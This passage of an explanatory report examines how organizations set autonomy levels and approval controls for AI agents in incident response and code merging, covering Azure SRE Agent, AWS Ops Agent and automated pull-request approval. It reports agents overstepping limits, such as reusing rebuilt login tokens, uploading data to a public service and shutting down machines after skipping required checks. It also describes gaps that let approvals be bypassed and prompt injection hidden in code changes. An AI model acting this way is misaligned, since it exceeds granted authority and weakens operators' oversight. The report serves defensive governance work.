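| Bilal and colleagues | Authority granted to the system, with its safeguards | Rung 3 | Rung 3 or 4 | Rung 3 or 4 | Budgets for risk, and limits on how often it acts |

None of the scales ranks an agent that asks first as more autonomous than one that acts and then reports, but the same level number means different things on different scales. At Level 4, Sheridan and Verplank's computer suggests one option and takes no action, Feng's agent asks for approval of consequential actions, and the agent in *AI-GRACE* no longer needs routine approval. The same label can also have different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale with an older one in which "AI as a consultant" means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the user is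 the consultant and the agent leads. Two readers could therefore take a policy that puts an agent "at consultant level" to mean nearly opposite things. A conversion table can't fix this. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels only to approximate ranges of Sheridan and Verplank's.

An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues note that a safety test may rate an agent that earns money by itself as riskier than one that first needs a user's approval. But the risks are much the same if the second agent needs only a quick approval.

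Most of the scales give little guidance on how far and how fast an agent can act. Suppose a shared monitoring tool breaks and makes 40 of the shop's services look faulty at once. An agent with authority to act and report rolls back all 40 in two minutes. The agent's level permits each rollback, but together they undo a week of the company's work. Cuneo and colleagues anticipate this problem by requiring the organization to consider simultaneous actions, their order and their combined effect. They leave the limits to an Agent Operating Envelope, a written specification of permitted actions, accounts, data, limits and conditions for revoking authority. The envelope takes precedence over the level, which only summarizes it.

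### What telecom operators have learned

There is almost no evidence on how well the frameworks for AI agents work in practice. Cuneo and colleagues have not validated theirs empirically, Bara leaves field studies to future work, and the contracts in Bilal's survey are a proposed template.

The telephone industry uses a scale of autonomy for its networks. TM Forum, an industry association, defines six levels, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) explains that the levels apply to a defined job that a network does, not to the whole network. Under TM Forum's definitions, Level 4 covers only "select scenarios" and Level 5 covers "all scenarios", but press releases seldom mention this limit on Level 4.

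Operators' reported progress depends heavily on who measures it. A TM Forum report quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3. A survey by the consultancy Accenture, covered in Fierce Network's *Accenture*, puts 79% at Level 0 or 1. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organizations place themselves between Levels 1 and 3. For the last two figures to both be right, at least 67% of operators would have to be at Level 1, which would contradict the TM Forum report. The surveys reached different companies at different times, but that hardly explains so wide a gap. Both Accenture and NVIDIA sell to the industry.

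*Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, by the consultancy Bain, uses 45 results from TM Forum's evaluation tool, in which operators score themselves. Network change management, the job most like a checkout rollback, scored low. Bain attributes this to old support systems from many vendors and to the difficulty of sharing data across departments.

There is less evidence on whether a higher level makes a network run better. In Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, TM Forum's chief executive credits the program with lower costs and better service, based on the association's own benchmarking tools. Yet TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* calls the link between autonomy and measurable business results fragile. Participants at the meeting it describes wanted Level 4 to be backed by evidence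 such as shorter repair times.

*TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that by September 2026 TM Forum was urging operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify what they do. The telecom scale has given companies a common target and a way to compare jobs, but a level on the scale does not determine those limits or checks. An operator that reaches Level 4 still has to decide which commands its agent can run.

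### One level per agent, or one per action

A single autonomy level per agent is easy to remember. An engineer woken at night knows what the agent may do without consulting a table, and an auditor can check one setting. A single level is also easy to use across organizations. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment, so that other developers know what to expect. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels when sorting a company's internal agents by risk, with stricter governance for higher levels.

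A single level of autonomy is hard to set for an agent that can read logs, roll back the checkout and grant access rights. If the level suits the riskiest of these actions, people must approve every log query, and if it suits the most common one, nobody approves the access grants. The mode setting in Azure SRE Agent has a version of this problem because it treats all write commands alike. A certificate covers an agent only with particular tools in a particular place, so adding a tool that can change a database may invalidate it.

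Setting a level for each action in each environment avoids this. The agent can roll back freely in staging but ask first in production, and the shop can base each rule on how reversible the action is and how much damage it could do. However, twelve operations in three environments for four agents make 144 entries, which someone must revise whenever a tool changes. Feng and colleagues note that reliably determining which actions are consequential may be difficult. A script named "cleanup" could delete temporary files or customer records, and its name doesn't show which.

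The second approach is still better for operational decisions, because its upkeep is manageable and the alternative leaves the hard cases undecided. Most of the 144 entries would be identical, so a short list with a strict default for everything else is enough. A ceiling for each agent is also useful as long as its account permissions enforce it, since an agent that can't grant access doesn't need a rule about when to ask before granting it.

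### A decision register

Bara recommends a delegation registry, which a team keeps up to date with what it has delegated, at which tier, why, and how the AI has performed. Every delegation has a named human owner, because when only a "process" is accountable, nobody has enough reason to keep checking. A team can use the registry to govern live operations if it adds the limits from the operating envelope in *AI-GRACE* and the evidence requirements from Bilal's contracts. The registry works best if it describes autonomy levels in plain words, because the numbering schemes conflict so badly.

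The shop already lets its agent restart a stalled web server without approval but requires approval for other production changes. Its full entry for the checkout, with illustrative figures, might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Return the checkout service to the version that ran immediately before |
| Environment | Production |
| Who decides | The engineer on call, after the agent proposes it |
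| Evidence to attach | Failed payments above 3% for three minutes; the time of the release; the payment provider's status |
| What approval covers | One named version, for ten minutes |
| Exclusion | Any release that included a database migration, which goes to the data's owner |
| Permission | The agent's account can start this rollback but can't edit the pipeline or its thresholds |
| Limit on reach | One service; if a second looks faulty within the hour, the agent stops and reports both |
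| Limit on pace | One rollback a day, after which an engineer takes over |
| If nobody answers | After five minutes, alert the deputy; the agent does not proceed |
| Check afterwards | Failed payments below 1% within ten minutes, by monitoring the agent can't alter |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Reason | The agent has no record yet of rollbacks in production |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the agent's model, tools or permissions change |

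The fields for silence and expiry are the easiest to forget. The silence field specifies what the agent does when nobody responds. If it is left blank and an engineer misses an alert, the agent does something nobody decided it should do. The expiry field specifies when an approval ends, so that an approval given for one model doesn't carry over to its successor.

Other operations can share a shorter table until one of them needs a full entry.

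| Operation | In staging | In production | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Alone | Alone | No logs that hold personal data or secrets | Head of engineering |
| Restart a stalled web server | Alone | Alone | Three an hour, then ask | Operations lead |
| Roll back the checkout | Alone | With approval | See full entry | Head of payments |
| Deploy a patch | Alone | With approval | Canary at 5% of traffic first | Team that runs the service |
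| Migrate a database | Alone, on test data | With approval | A tested backup must exist | Data's owner |
| Delete data | With approval | People only | None: the agent's account can't delete in production | Data's owner |
| Grant access rights | People only | People only | None: the agent's account lacks the right | Senior administrator |
| Change thresholds, approval rules or the register | People only | People only | The agent may propose a change | Head of engineering |
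| Anything not listed | With approval | With approval | One action per approval | Engineer on call |

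## Investigating and repairing live systems

In most incident response products, the agent can generally investigate without asking, but a person decides whether to change anything. Azure SRE Agent usually works this way too, but several of its settings can let the agent make changes without a person's approval, and some of them are easy to overlook.

### An alert at 3:47 a.m.

In an example from Microsoft, a production web service is running out of memory at 3:47 a.m., and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call engineers, raises an alarm. The agent is in review mode, so it must ask before changing anything.

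| Step | What the agent does alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Acknowledges the alarm in PagerDuty | Nothing |
| Evidence | Finds memory at 94% after a two-hour rise, and no recent releases | Nothing |
| Diagnosis | Recalls a similar incident that a restart resolved | Nothing |
| Proposed repair | Recommends a restart and lists its evidence | Nothing yet |
| Execution | Restarts the service once it has approval | Whether to approve or deny the restart |
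| Verification | Finds memory at 42% and reports the incident resolved | Nothing |

The person makes one decision, using evidence that the agent selected.

Acknowledging an alarm usually stops it from passing to the next engineer on the rota. If nobody then sees the agent's request for approval, the service stays slow and nobody else is woken. Microsoft describes the agent as handling this incident "while you sleep", but in review mode the agent must wait for someone to approve the restart.

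The diagnosis is also weak. Memory use that climbs for two hours often means a leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. A restart lowers memory use whatever the cause but doesn't fix a leak, so the 42% reading shows little more than that the restart happened. It would be better to check memory use again two hours later, and to have an engineer look for the leak in the morning instead of trusting the word "resolved".

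Still, organizations have a reason to let agents propose changes but not make them. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs.

### One restart under four settings

A customer creating an Azure SRE Agent chooses one of two permission levels. A Reader agent can look at resources, while a Privileged agent can also change them. The customer separately chooses review or autonomous mode. For a restart of a slow production service, the settings combine as follows.

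| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | The agent proposes the restart, an administrator presses "Approve action", and the agent uses its own rights | The agent restarts the service at once and reports afterwards |
| Reader | The agent asks an administrator to press "Grant permissions", then uses that person's rights | Same as in review mode |

Three of the four combinations need a person. With a Reader agent, one click both approves the action and lets the agent use the administrator's rights, which may be much broader than a restart requires. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that, although the request states a scope, an agent in a deep investigation reuses those rights for every operation in that task, not just the one that prompted the request.

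Even a Reader agent can make some changes. At both levels, Microsoft gives the agent a role that lets it acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, the account that contains its Azure resources. So an agent that can't restart a server can still close the alert about it. The shop's register requires monitoring that the agent can't alter, so the shop would need a separate monitor for its checks.

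#### Two defaults that point in different directions

The agent-wide mode defaults to review. But that mode applies only where nobody has set a more specific one, and Microsoft lists autonomous as the default for both response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of incident, and scheduled tasks. Its recommendations are more cautious:

| Situation | Recommended mode |
|---|---|
| Production incidents | Review |
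| Security alerts | Review |
| Incidents in staging or development | Autonomous |
| Daily health checks | Autonomous |
| Cost and usage reports | Autonomous |

Health checks and reports normally change nothing, and a bad restart in staging doesn't affect customers, so letting an agent do these tasks on its own carries little risk. Microsoft doesn't explain why it is cautious about security alerts, but a likely reason is that an attacker may have written some of the logs the agent reads.

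A team that creates a response plan for production and leaves the default in place would get the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. At first this may do no harm, because new agents have Reader access and even an autonomous plan must ask for an administrator's rights. The protection ends when someone gives the agent write access, perhaps for an unrelated task. Every plan still set to autonomous can then make changes without approval, although nobody has touched a mode setting. Before granting write access, a team should therefore check the mode of every existing plan. (Microsoft advises starting in review mode and watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks.)

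### Who can approve, and who can remove the approval

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* suggests giving that role to reliability managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. First responders get the Standard User role, which lets them request a restart but not approve it, so an on-call engineer may have to wake a manager for approval at night.

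A third role, Author, is for engineers who customize the agent. Authors can't approve actions, but they can write response plans, and each plan sets the agent's mode. According to Microsoft's documentation, an Author can therefore write a plan that lets the agent perform restarts without approval. Microsoft says a Standard User who creates a scheduled task through the API can't select a mode above the agent's global mode, but it describes no such limit for response plans. An organization that wants one should review changes to response plans as carefully as changes to code.

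Users can also get around the administrator through the rules described in Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, which allow particular commands, block them or require the agent to ask first. Any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation, and the matching command then runs immediately, even in review mode. This sensibly gives engineers a temporary override during an incident, but it also lets someone without the right to approve a restart remove the need for approval.

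An administrator might try to prevent this with a rule that tells the agent to ask for approval. That rule doesn't guarantee a human decision, because an "allow" rule overrides it and autonomous mode approves the request automatically. Users' rules can't override a "deny" rule, but it blocks the command for everyone. An administrator can instead create a hook, a custom check that runs before a command. If the hook returns "ask", a person must approve the command, regardless of the mode or other rules. A company that wants a person to decide on every production restart should use a hook, which only administrators can create, rather than rely on review mode.

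Unlike the modes, the rules can distinguish between write commands. They can match the text of a command, so the shop could allow restarts but deny role assignments.

### Actions without an approval button

Review mode shows approval buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. According to Microsoft, the agent can send an email, post to Microsoft Teams or query an outside data source based on its own reasoning and the response plan. An email to a customer, which can't be taken back, can therefore go out without approval, even though a restart that takes a minute requires it. Companies that connect their agent to email need to add their own control.

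Other actions have no button because the agent won't perform them at all. It refuses commands that delete or remove resources and all commands for Key Vault, where Azure customers keep passwords and encryption keys. It also won't change any resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. A person who wants to delete something must do it in the Azure portal.

Between these extremes, people approve changes with very different consequences by clicking the same button. In a Microsoft demonstration, a web application lost contact with its database because someone had disabled public access to the database. The agent re-enabled public access and added a firewall rule, with "just approval clicks" from a person. That was fine in a demonstration, but in a real company someone may have disabled access on purpose, and an approver who looks only at the failing health check could restore it without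 asking why.

### AWS and narrower products

The nearest equivalent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) is AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. When a ticket or alarm arrives, it starts investigating, groups alarms from the same event, and looks for the cause. It then proposes an exact operation, the resource to change, and the steps for undoing the change. AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve" and describes no equivalent of Microsoft's autonomous mode for such changes. After a repair, the agent checks whether the problem is gone, as Microsoft's does.

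AWS's *Document history* lists the feature for making these changes under 25 August 2026. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026), published three days later, describes a test of the feature on two deliberately broken systems. The feature was off by default, so Takayama had to register a role that set the agent's maximum permissions and then switch the feature on. For each approved change, AWS issued temporary credentials that covered only that operation.

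In the first test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's repair plan included restoring the rule, but the agent couldn't do this because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second test, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. According to the AWS documentation Takayama quotes, the agent refuses deletions even when an operator approves them. It also refuses changes to the boundaries that limit its own permissions.

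AWS was stricter than Microsoft about a similar repair. The agent in Microsoft's demonstration could add a firewall rule after a person clicked to approve it. AWS's agent couldn't restore the rule at any level of approval, so a person had to make a correct repair by hand. AWS has since loosened some limits, extending approved actions to outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty in November. Since 2 December its documentation has also covered running a repair plan one stage at a time.

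AWS customers can also send the repair through their normal release process. In one setup AWS describes, a coding agent turns the repair plan into a pull request, a developer reviews it, and the pipeline deploys the change after the merge. This is slower than a direct repair, but the change goes through the same checks as any other.

Other products give the agent more or less freedom than these two. OpsPilot's *Coworker Modes* describes an agent with three modes, the last of which repairs "approved patterns" without an engineer. A person approves a type of repair in advance and does not see each case. A version of Microsoft's agent built into Azure Container Apps, a service for running applications, is more restricted. Microsoft says it can't change anything and needs approval even to read. It works under the identity of the person who opened the session, so it sees only what that person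 may see.

### What customers turn on

Most customers seem to delegate less than a product's settings allow. In a guide to diagnosing web servers, Microsoft writes that customers typically start with read-only investigation and carry out repairs through their own staff or pipelines. Elsewhere, it says that many teams prefer the agent to open a ticket. OpsPilot also says that most teams don't start in autonomous mode. These statements are more believable because the vendors would gain from reporting more autonomy, but none of them includes figures.

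There seems to be no public figure for the share of customers' repairs that run without approval. The closest figure covers Microsoft's own use. When it released the agent to all customers in 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 agents across its own services had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. It didn't say in how many of them a person had approved the repair.

Microsoft writes that AI agents can currently run reads in production without human approval, but every change needs approval and deletions are blocked. If the same rules applied when Microsoft counted those incidents, a person approved every repair that changed production. Microsoft doesn't say whether they did, so the count can't be used to estimate how many repairs were made without approval.

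Interviews give a clearer view of individual teams but cover only a few. Two of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied involve agents for reliability engineering. Case C16 is the read-only agent that writes bug reports to help engineers sort incidents. Its team also placed software between the agent and its tools to hide the details of the live system. In case C10, the agent recommends actions and engineers carry them out. This gives the agent less autonomy than review mode, in which the agent runs the repair once a person consents.

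Distrust of the agents' judgment is only part of the explanation. In both cases, Pan and colleagues found that having to fit an agent into older systems and meet their security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the team could use it. The C10 team also struggled with accuracy as tasks grew more complex, and it kept older models running because new ones could break its agent's workflow. A better model might improve accuracy but would not change the compliance rules. The interviews date from 2025, so either team may have changed its approach since.

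Much less is known about the people in these arrangements. Bilal and colleagues classify research on how people work with automation as evidence from outside network and IT operations. They warn against assuming that its principles have already been validated in language-model systems that can make changes. They also want evaluations to measure human intervention alongside diagnosis, safety and recovery. Until evaluations do, a company that requires approval for every restart is relying on a plausible assumption about what its engineers will notice.

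### Restricting the environment instead

In August 2026, Microsoft argued that adding approvals is the wrong way to make such agents safe. If a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system, one click at a time. Microsoft proposes assuming that the agent will eventually do something wrong, and building its surroundings so that the wrong action fails. It bases this on four incidents with its own agent, none of which involved an attacker:

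- When its access token for GitHub expired, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for reuse.
- Because it had no tool for reading images, the agent uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent came across a password in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
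- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the agent writes now runs in an isolated virtual machine, which blocks outgoing connections by default. When a tool needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder credential, which a proxy outside the machine exchanges for a real one for one request to one destination. The agent's access to tools and data also depends on who is using it, so a junior employee can't use it to gain a senior employee's access.

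None of this establishes whether a permitted change is a good idea, so Microsoft is building an independent guard that scores each proposed change on the operation, its target and the evidence behind it. Low-risk changes with current evidence would run, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design. It also concedes that people should still review irreversible actions with serious consequences.

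The first three incidents support the argument well. In the GitHub case, the person involved completed the login. Neither the upload nor the saved password would have triggered an approval button in review mode, because neither was an operation on Azure infrastructure. Blocking the connection would have stopped the upload even with nobody watching.

The shutdown is a harder case for Microsoft. The agent had the authority to shut the machine down, so stricter credential handling would not have helped, and the approval policy didn't cover the route the agent used. The proposed guard might have caught the missing checks, but its scoring involves judgment, can go wrong, and depends on someone having correctly recorded which machines are disposable. A simpler control would be a fixed rule, outside the agent, that blocks a shutdown unless all five results are present.

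Restrictions can also have gaps, and Microsoft reports that it recently closed two. In one, the agent could still perform a blocked action through another channel. In the other, an outside tool server could expand what it offered after the customer had connected it, without being detected. Such gaps are hard to see from outside, while a request for approval at least gives someone a chance to object. Approval also records who accepted the risk, which a score doesn't, so the company would still need an owner for each type of automatic repair.

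Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because customers pay for the work its agents do, and agents do less while they wait for approval. But the argument doesn't depend on removing every approval. The shop could let its agent restart a web server that stores no data, give the agent's account no other rights and cap the number of restarts. A wrong decision would then interrupt service for about a minute. Those limits wouldn't be enough for a server that might hold the only copy of an order, because a cap on restarts can't recover a lost order.

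## Merging and deploying code

A restart can affect customers immediately, but finished code affects them only after a person or program merges and deploys it. A company can therefore let a coding agent work freely and still leave the release to a person. Some companies do this, while others have begun to let software approve whole classes of changes.

Merging and deploying are separate steps, but when deployment follows within minutes, whoever approves the merge has in effect approved the release. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, pushes code to production hundreds of times a day. Merged code takes 12 minutes on average to go live, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

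Engineers at Rootly, which makes incident-management software, told InfoQ (2026) that the real review takes place after the merge, as they switch a feature on for their own team, then a few customers, then 10%, then everyone. So the decision to widen the rollout matters more at Rootly than the decision to merge.

### What agents could change by May 2026

Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and the public documentation of commercial products. Most of the systems, including commercial tools from Nx, Datadog and Gitar, submit their fixes as pull requests. Repairnator, a research prototype, watches for failed builds, writes a patch and opens a pull request for a person to review. None of the systems let an agent change the pipeline's own rules without a person's approval.

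Barnes and colleagues also found that nearly everything keeping these systems safe was outside the agent, in review rules, repository permissions and policy gates. No system used formal verification of the agent's behaviour or had safety constraints that worked independently of that infrastructure. If a company loosens its review rules, it can't count on the agent to make up for it.

The paper synthesizes representative examples, and Barnes and colleagues say it is not a systematic review. They also warn that vendors' documentation may be incomplete or shaped by marketing. Documentation describes a product as sold, but a customer may configure it quite differently. Companies that let an agent edit their deployment policy also have little reason to advertise it. The finding is good evidence of how vendors designed their products up to spring 2026, but it can't show how often companies delegate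 more to agents.

### Agents that return finished pull requests

Stripe, whose code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year, runs coding agents it calls minions. Stripe's *Minions* reports that an engineer usually starts an agent with a Slack message. The agent then writes the change, tests it and prepares a pull request unsupervised. If the engineer likes the result, they open the pull request and ask another engineer to review it.

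The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that the company merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, up from 1,000 in the first part. People review all of them. Stripe doesn't say how many pull requests reviewers rejected or what its total output is, so the agents' success rate and their share of that output can't be calculated from these figures.

Stripe's agents need no approval for individual commands. Each works on a separate cloud machine that can't reach production or real customer data, so a mistake affects only that machine. An agent can run the full test suite at most twice, and if the code still fails, the work goes back to the engineer. Stripe also hard-codes some steps, such as style checks, so agents can't skip them.

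Stripe treats the engineer who launches an agent as the author of the agent's code change. If it treated the agent as the author, that engineer could approve the change without anyone else seeing the code.

Agents at two other companies also hand work to people as finished pull requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe that keeps pricing and promotional pages current in more than 90 countries. Its agents build and verify the pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight to improve scores on research evaluations and return finished pull requests by morning.

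Engineering teams at Adobe and Nuro use Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer allows or blocks each action while the agent works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, gives the usual reason, which is that a person who approves every command holds up the work once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The engineers therefore judge the result and leave the individual steps to software. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't say who merges the pull requests or how many the engineers reject. It still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

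### Changes that merge without a human reviewer

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools for developers, lets its agent approve low-risk changes to one of its largest codebases. The codebase contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboard, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains that a language model first reads each change and labels it high or low risk. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

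Other companies also let software approve some code changes. At Intercom, a set of reviewing agents had approved over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer by April 2026. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes that AI had written, reviewed and approved went to production. Stark reports that software at Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, approved its first low-risk pull request on 13 March 2026. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how the messaging company Customer.io sorts changes into routine, structural and critical.

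| Company | Software can approve | People still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Styling and other interface changes, tests, documentation, refactoring, features that are switched off | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure; any change to 100 or more files; protected parts of the code |
| Intercom | Small, well-scoped changes | Any change for which an engineer requests human review |
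| Ona | Changes its agent rates low-risk | All other changes, and any change to the agent's criteria, prompt or model |
| Customer.io | Routine changes, such as documentation, configuration files and minor updates | Changes to architecture or infrastructure, and changes that break compatibility |

(Intercom's agent won't approve a large change at all, and tells the author to break it up.)

The companies mostly agree about documentation and infrastructure, but Customer.io surprisingly treats configuration files as routine. Hilton found that most incidents at Google start with a push of new software or configuration. A configuration file might set the colour of a button or the error rate at which a release rolls back, so the file type alone is a poor guide to a change's risk.

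The companies also disagree about how much the size of a change matters. Intercom's size limit encourages engineers to make small changes, which are easier to understand and roll back. Rootly's engineers argue that blast radius, or how much a change could affect, is now a better signal than the number of lines changed. InfoQ reports that the backup company Rewind has built its review tool on the same principle. A small change is easier to check but can still do great damage. For example, changing one digit in the shop's rollback threshold would pass any size limit. Vercel combines the two approaches, using a model to assess the content of changes and a fixed rule to send very large ones to people.

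Automatic merging is older than coding agents. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests over several years, most of them merged with no human involved. Much of that work came from scripts that made the same simple edit across many programs. Spotify later added an agent for edits too complex for a script, but the 2.5 million total doesn't show how many of the agent's changes were merged without review.

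Public data can't show how often agents merge their own work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 43.3% of pull requests from Google's agent Jules were merged, compared with 91.5% for Claude Code. It warns that a high merge rate with few reviews means that agents are merging their own work, so a high rate doesn't prove that people accepted the code.

#### How well the sorting works

Engineers at Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Since reverts were so rare in both groups, the comparison mainly suggests that Vercel picked a safe class of change. It doesn't show whether riskier changes could safely skip review. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because a change's author could ask for a review. Reverts also don't include bugs that someone fixed with a later change.

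Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. About one security change in 12 is therefore labeled low risk and can merge without a reviewer, unless it touches a protected part of the code or at least 100 files. Vercel says it prefers false alarms to misses, but it also tells the model to choose "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the code.

Someone could also try to trick the model by hiding instructions in a change. Vercel gives the model no tools and lets it return only the two labels, so an attack can't make it run a command. Vercel also never automatically approves changes by first-time contributors. It says the worst an attack could do is get one low-risk change approved, but an attacker would want to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. The fixed rules for protected code are a stronger defence because hidden instructions can't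 alter them.

#### Whether these are counterexamples

These arrangements contradict part of the account that Barnes and colleagues gave in May, which described the major platforms as keeping merges under human authority. Several companies have now handed that authority to AI for some of their code. GitHub has since given its customers the option too, by letting Copilot approvals count toward a merge.

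The stronger finding is that people set the pipeline's own rules at all of these companies. Deciding that documentation changes need no reviewer is a control-plane decision, while approving one of those changes is a data-plane decision. Ona explicitly keeps control-plane decisions with people. Its head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the reviewing agent's criteria or prompt, and Ona treats a new model as a material change to the policy.

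Vercel's model comes closer to having authority over the review rules. People wrote the two categories, but the model decides whether each change needs human review. It can't rewrite the rule, but if an update made the model more lenient, the effect would be much the same. Vercel's engineers can flag wrong labels, and the company tracks reverts every week, which would help it notice such a shift. These are only a few companies that chose to publish, and others may have given agents more authority over the rules.

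### A healthcare platform with one human operator

The companies above employ engineers who can read the code when needed, but the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study could not realistically read hers. Her healthcare practice used its agent-built platform for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

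| Stage | What the agents did | What the operator kept |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposed an approach | Described the feature, then approved or revised the approach |
| Writing | Wrote the code and ran the tests | No line-by-line review |
| Reviewing | Reviewed each change in a separate session, without the developer agent's conversation | Ordered wider audits when she wanted them |
| Hard decisions | Models from several providers answered the same question independently | Weighed their answers and decided |
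| Lasting instructions | Proposed lessons for later sessions | Chose which lessons to store |
| Release | Brought the change as far as staging | Tried it there and approved it for production |
| Production data | Had no access | Kept it behind file permissions and the system's design |

The agent reread the project's rulebook at the start of every session, so a bad lesson in it could have affected all later work. By approving each lesson, she kept control over the agent's lasting instructions without reading any code.

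Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as a scheduling page. She couldn't use it to check whether a backup was usable, so she relied on software reports, some of which were wrong. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so a check that never ran did not lower the score.

The most serious failure was the monitor that disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair work that wasn't broken. If the monitor reached production by the usual route, the operator approved its code once, and that approval covered every later repair without limiting how often the monitor could attempt them. A cap on repeated repairs, like the shop's limit of three restarts an hour, would probably have reduced the disruption.

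She doesn't "trust a test just because it passes," so she responded to such failures by having agents recreate a known fault and confirm that the relevant check failed.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's accumulated checks with four outside references: two lists of common web security risks, a list of common software weaknesses and the US security rule for health data. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1%). The project had no trained engineer and nobody consulted the references while building the checks, so the overlap is impressive, although the models may have learned these public references in training. Coverage means only that a check exists, and several of the platform's checks had already proved unreliable.

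This is a single case, and the operator helped create the process the study describes, which may have made her account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or legally compliant, or that it had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise. The case is most useful for its failures, which the project's records document.

### Separation of duties

The operator was the only person involved in each release. Auditors often object to that because separation of duties bars the author of a change from approving it alone. Requiring a second person helps catch mistakes and means that a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice to release a harmful change.

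PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is among the more specific standards. Version 4.0.1 requires a review of custom software before release. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result. That wording leaves room for automated review, but every change to production still needs documented approval from an authorized party.

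NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, leaves more to the organization. In Revision 5, the control on separation of duties requires an organization to identify which duties it needs to separate and to set access rights accordingly. Another control requires it to review and approve changes to controlled systems, taking security and privacy into account. A stricter, optional control requires two people for whichever changes the organization selects.

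Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined change management process but don't specifically require manual peer review. That agrees with Manji's reading of SOC 2, but it is too general for PCI DSS, under which a company would have to show that an agent counts as an authorized party. Vercel avoids most of this problem by sending payment changes to people.

Two companies say their auditors have accepted code review by software. Intercom says it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that its process meets the requirements of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks, though it doesn't name PCI DSS. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a similar policy that another company agreed with its auditors at Richey May. Under that policy, low-risk changes can merge after an AI review with no unresolved problems, while high-risk changes need human review.

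#### Can one agent check another?

A second agent can help catch honest mistakes. Intercom's reviewer flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless but contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A busy colleague would probably have missed that. The benefit shrinks if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. On the healthcare platform, the reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla note that the reviewers may have shared its blind spots. A fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation but not of the agents' shared training.

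The reviewer must also be able to block a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate that prevents the change. At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent combines the findings of up to seven specialist reviewers, approves clean code and blocks merges with serious problems. A cautious company could let the agent block merges but not approve them, so that it adds a check without replacing human review.

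Protecting against a dishonest insider is harder. An engineer can direct the agent that writes a change and may know exactly what the reviewing agent looks for. If the reviewing agent rejects the change, the engineer can reword it and try again many times, whereas a human reviewer would start asking questions. If the engineer can also edit the reviewing agent's instructions, writing and review are no longer separate in practice. If both agents work through the engineer's own account, as at Bashi AI, the record of who wrote and reviewed the change is also misleading.

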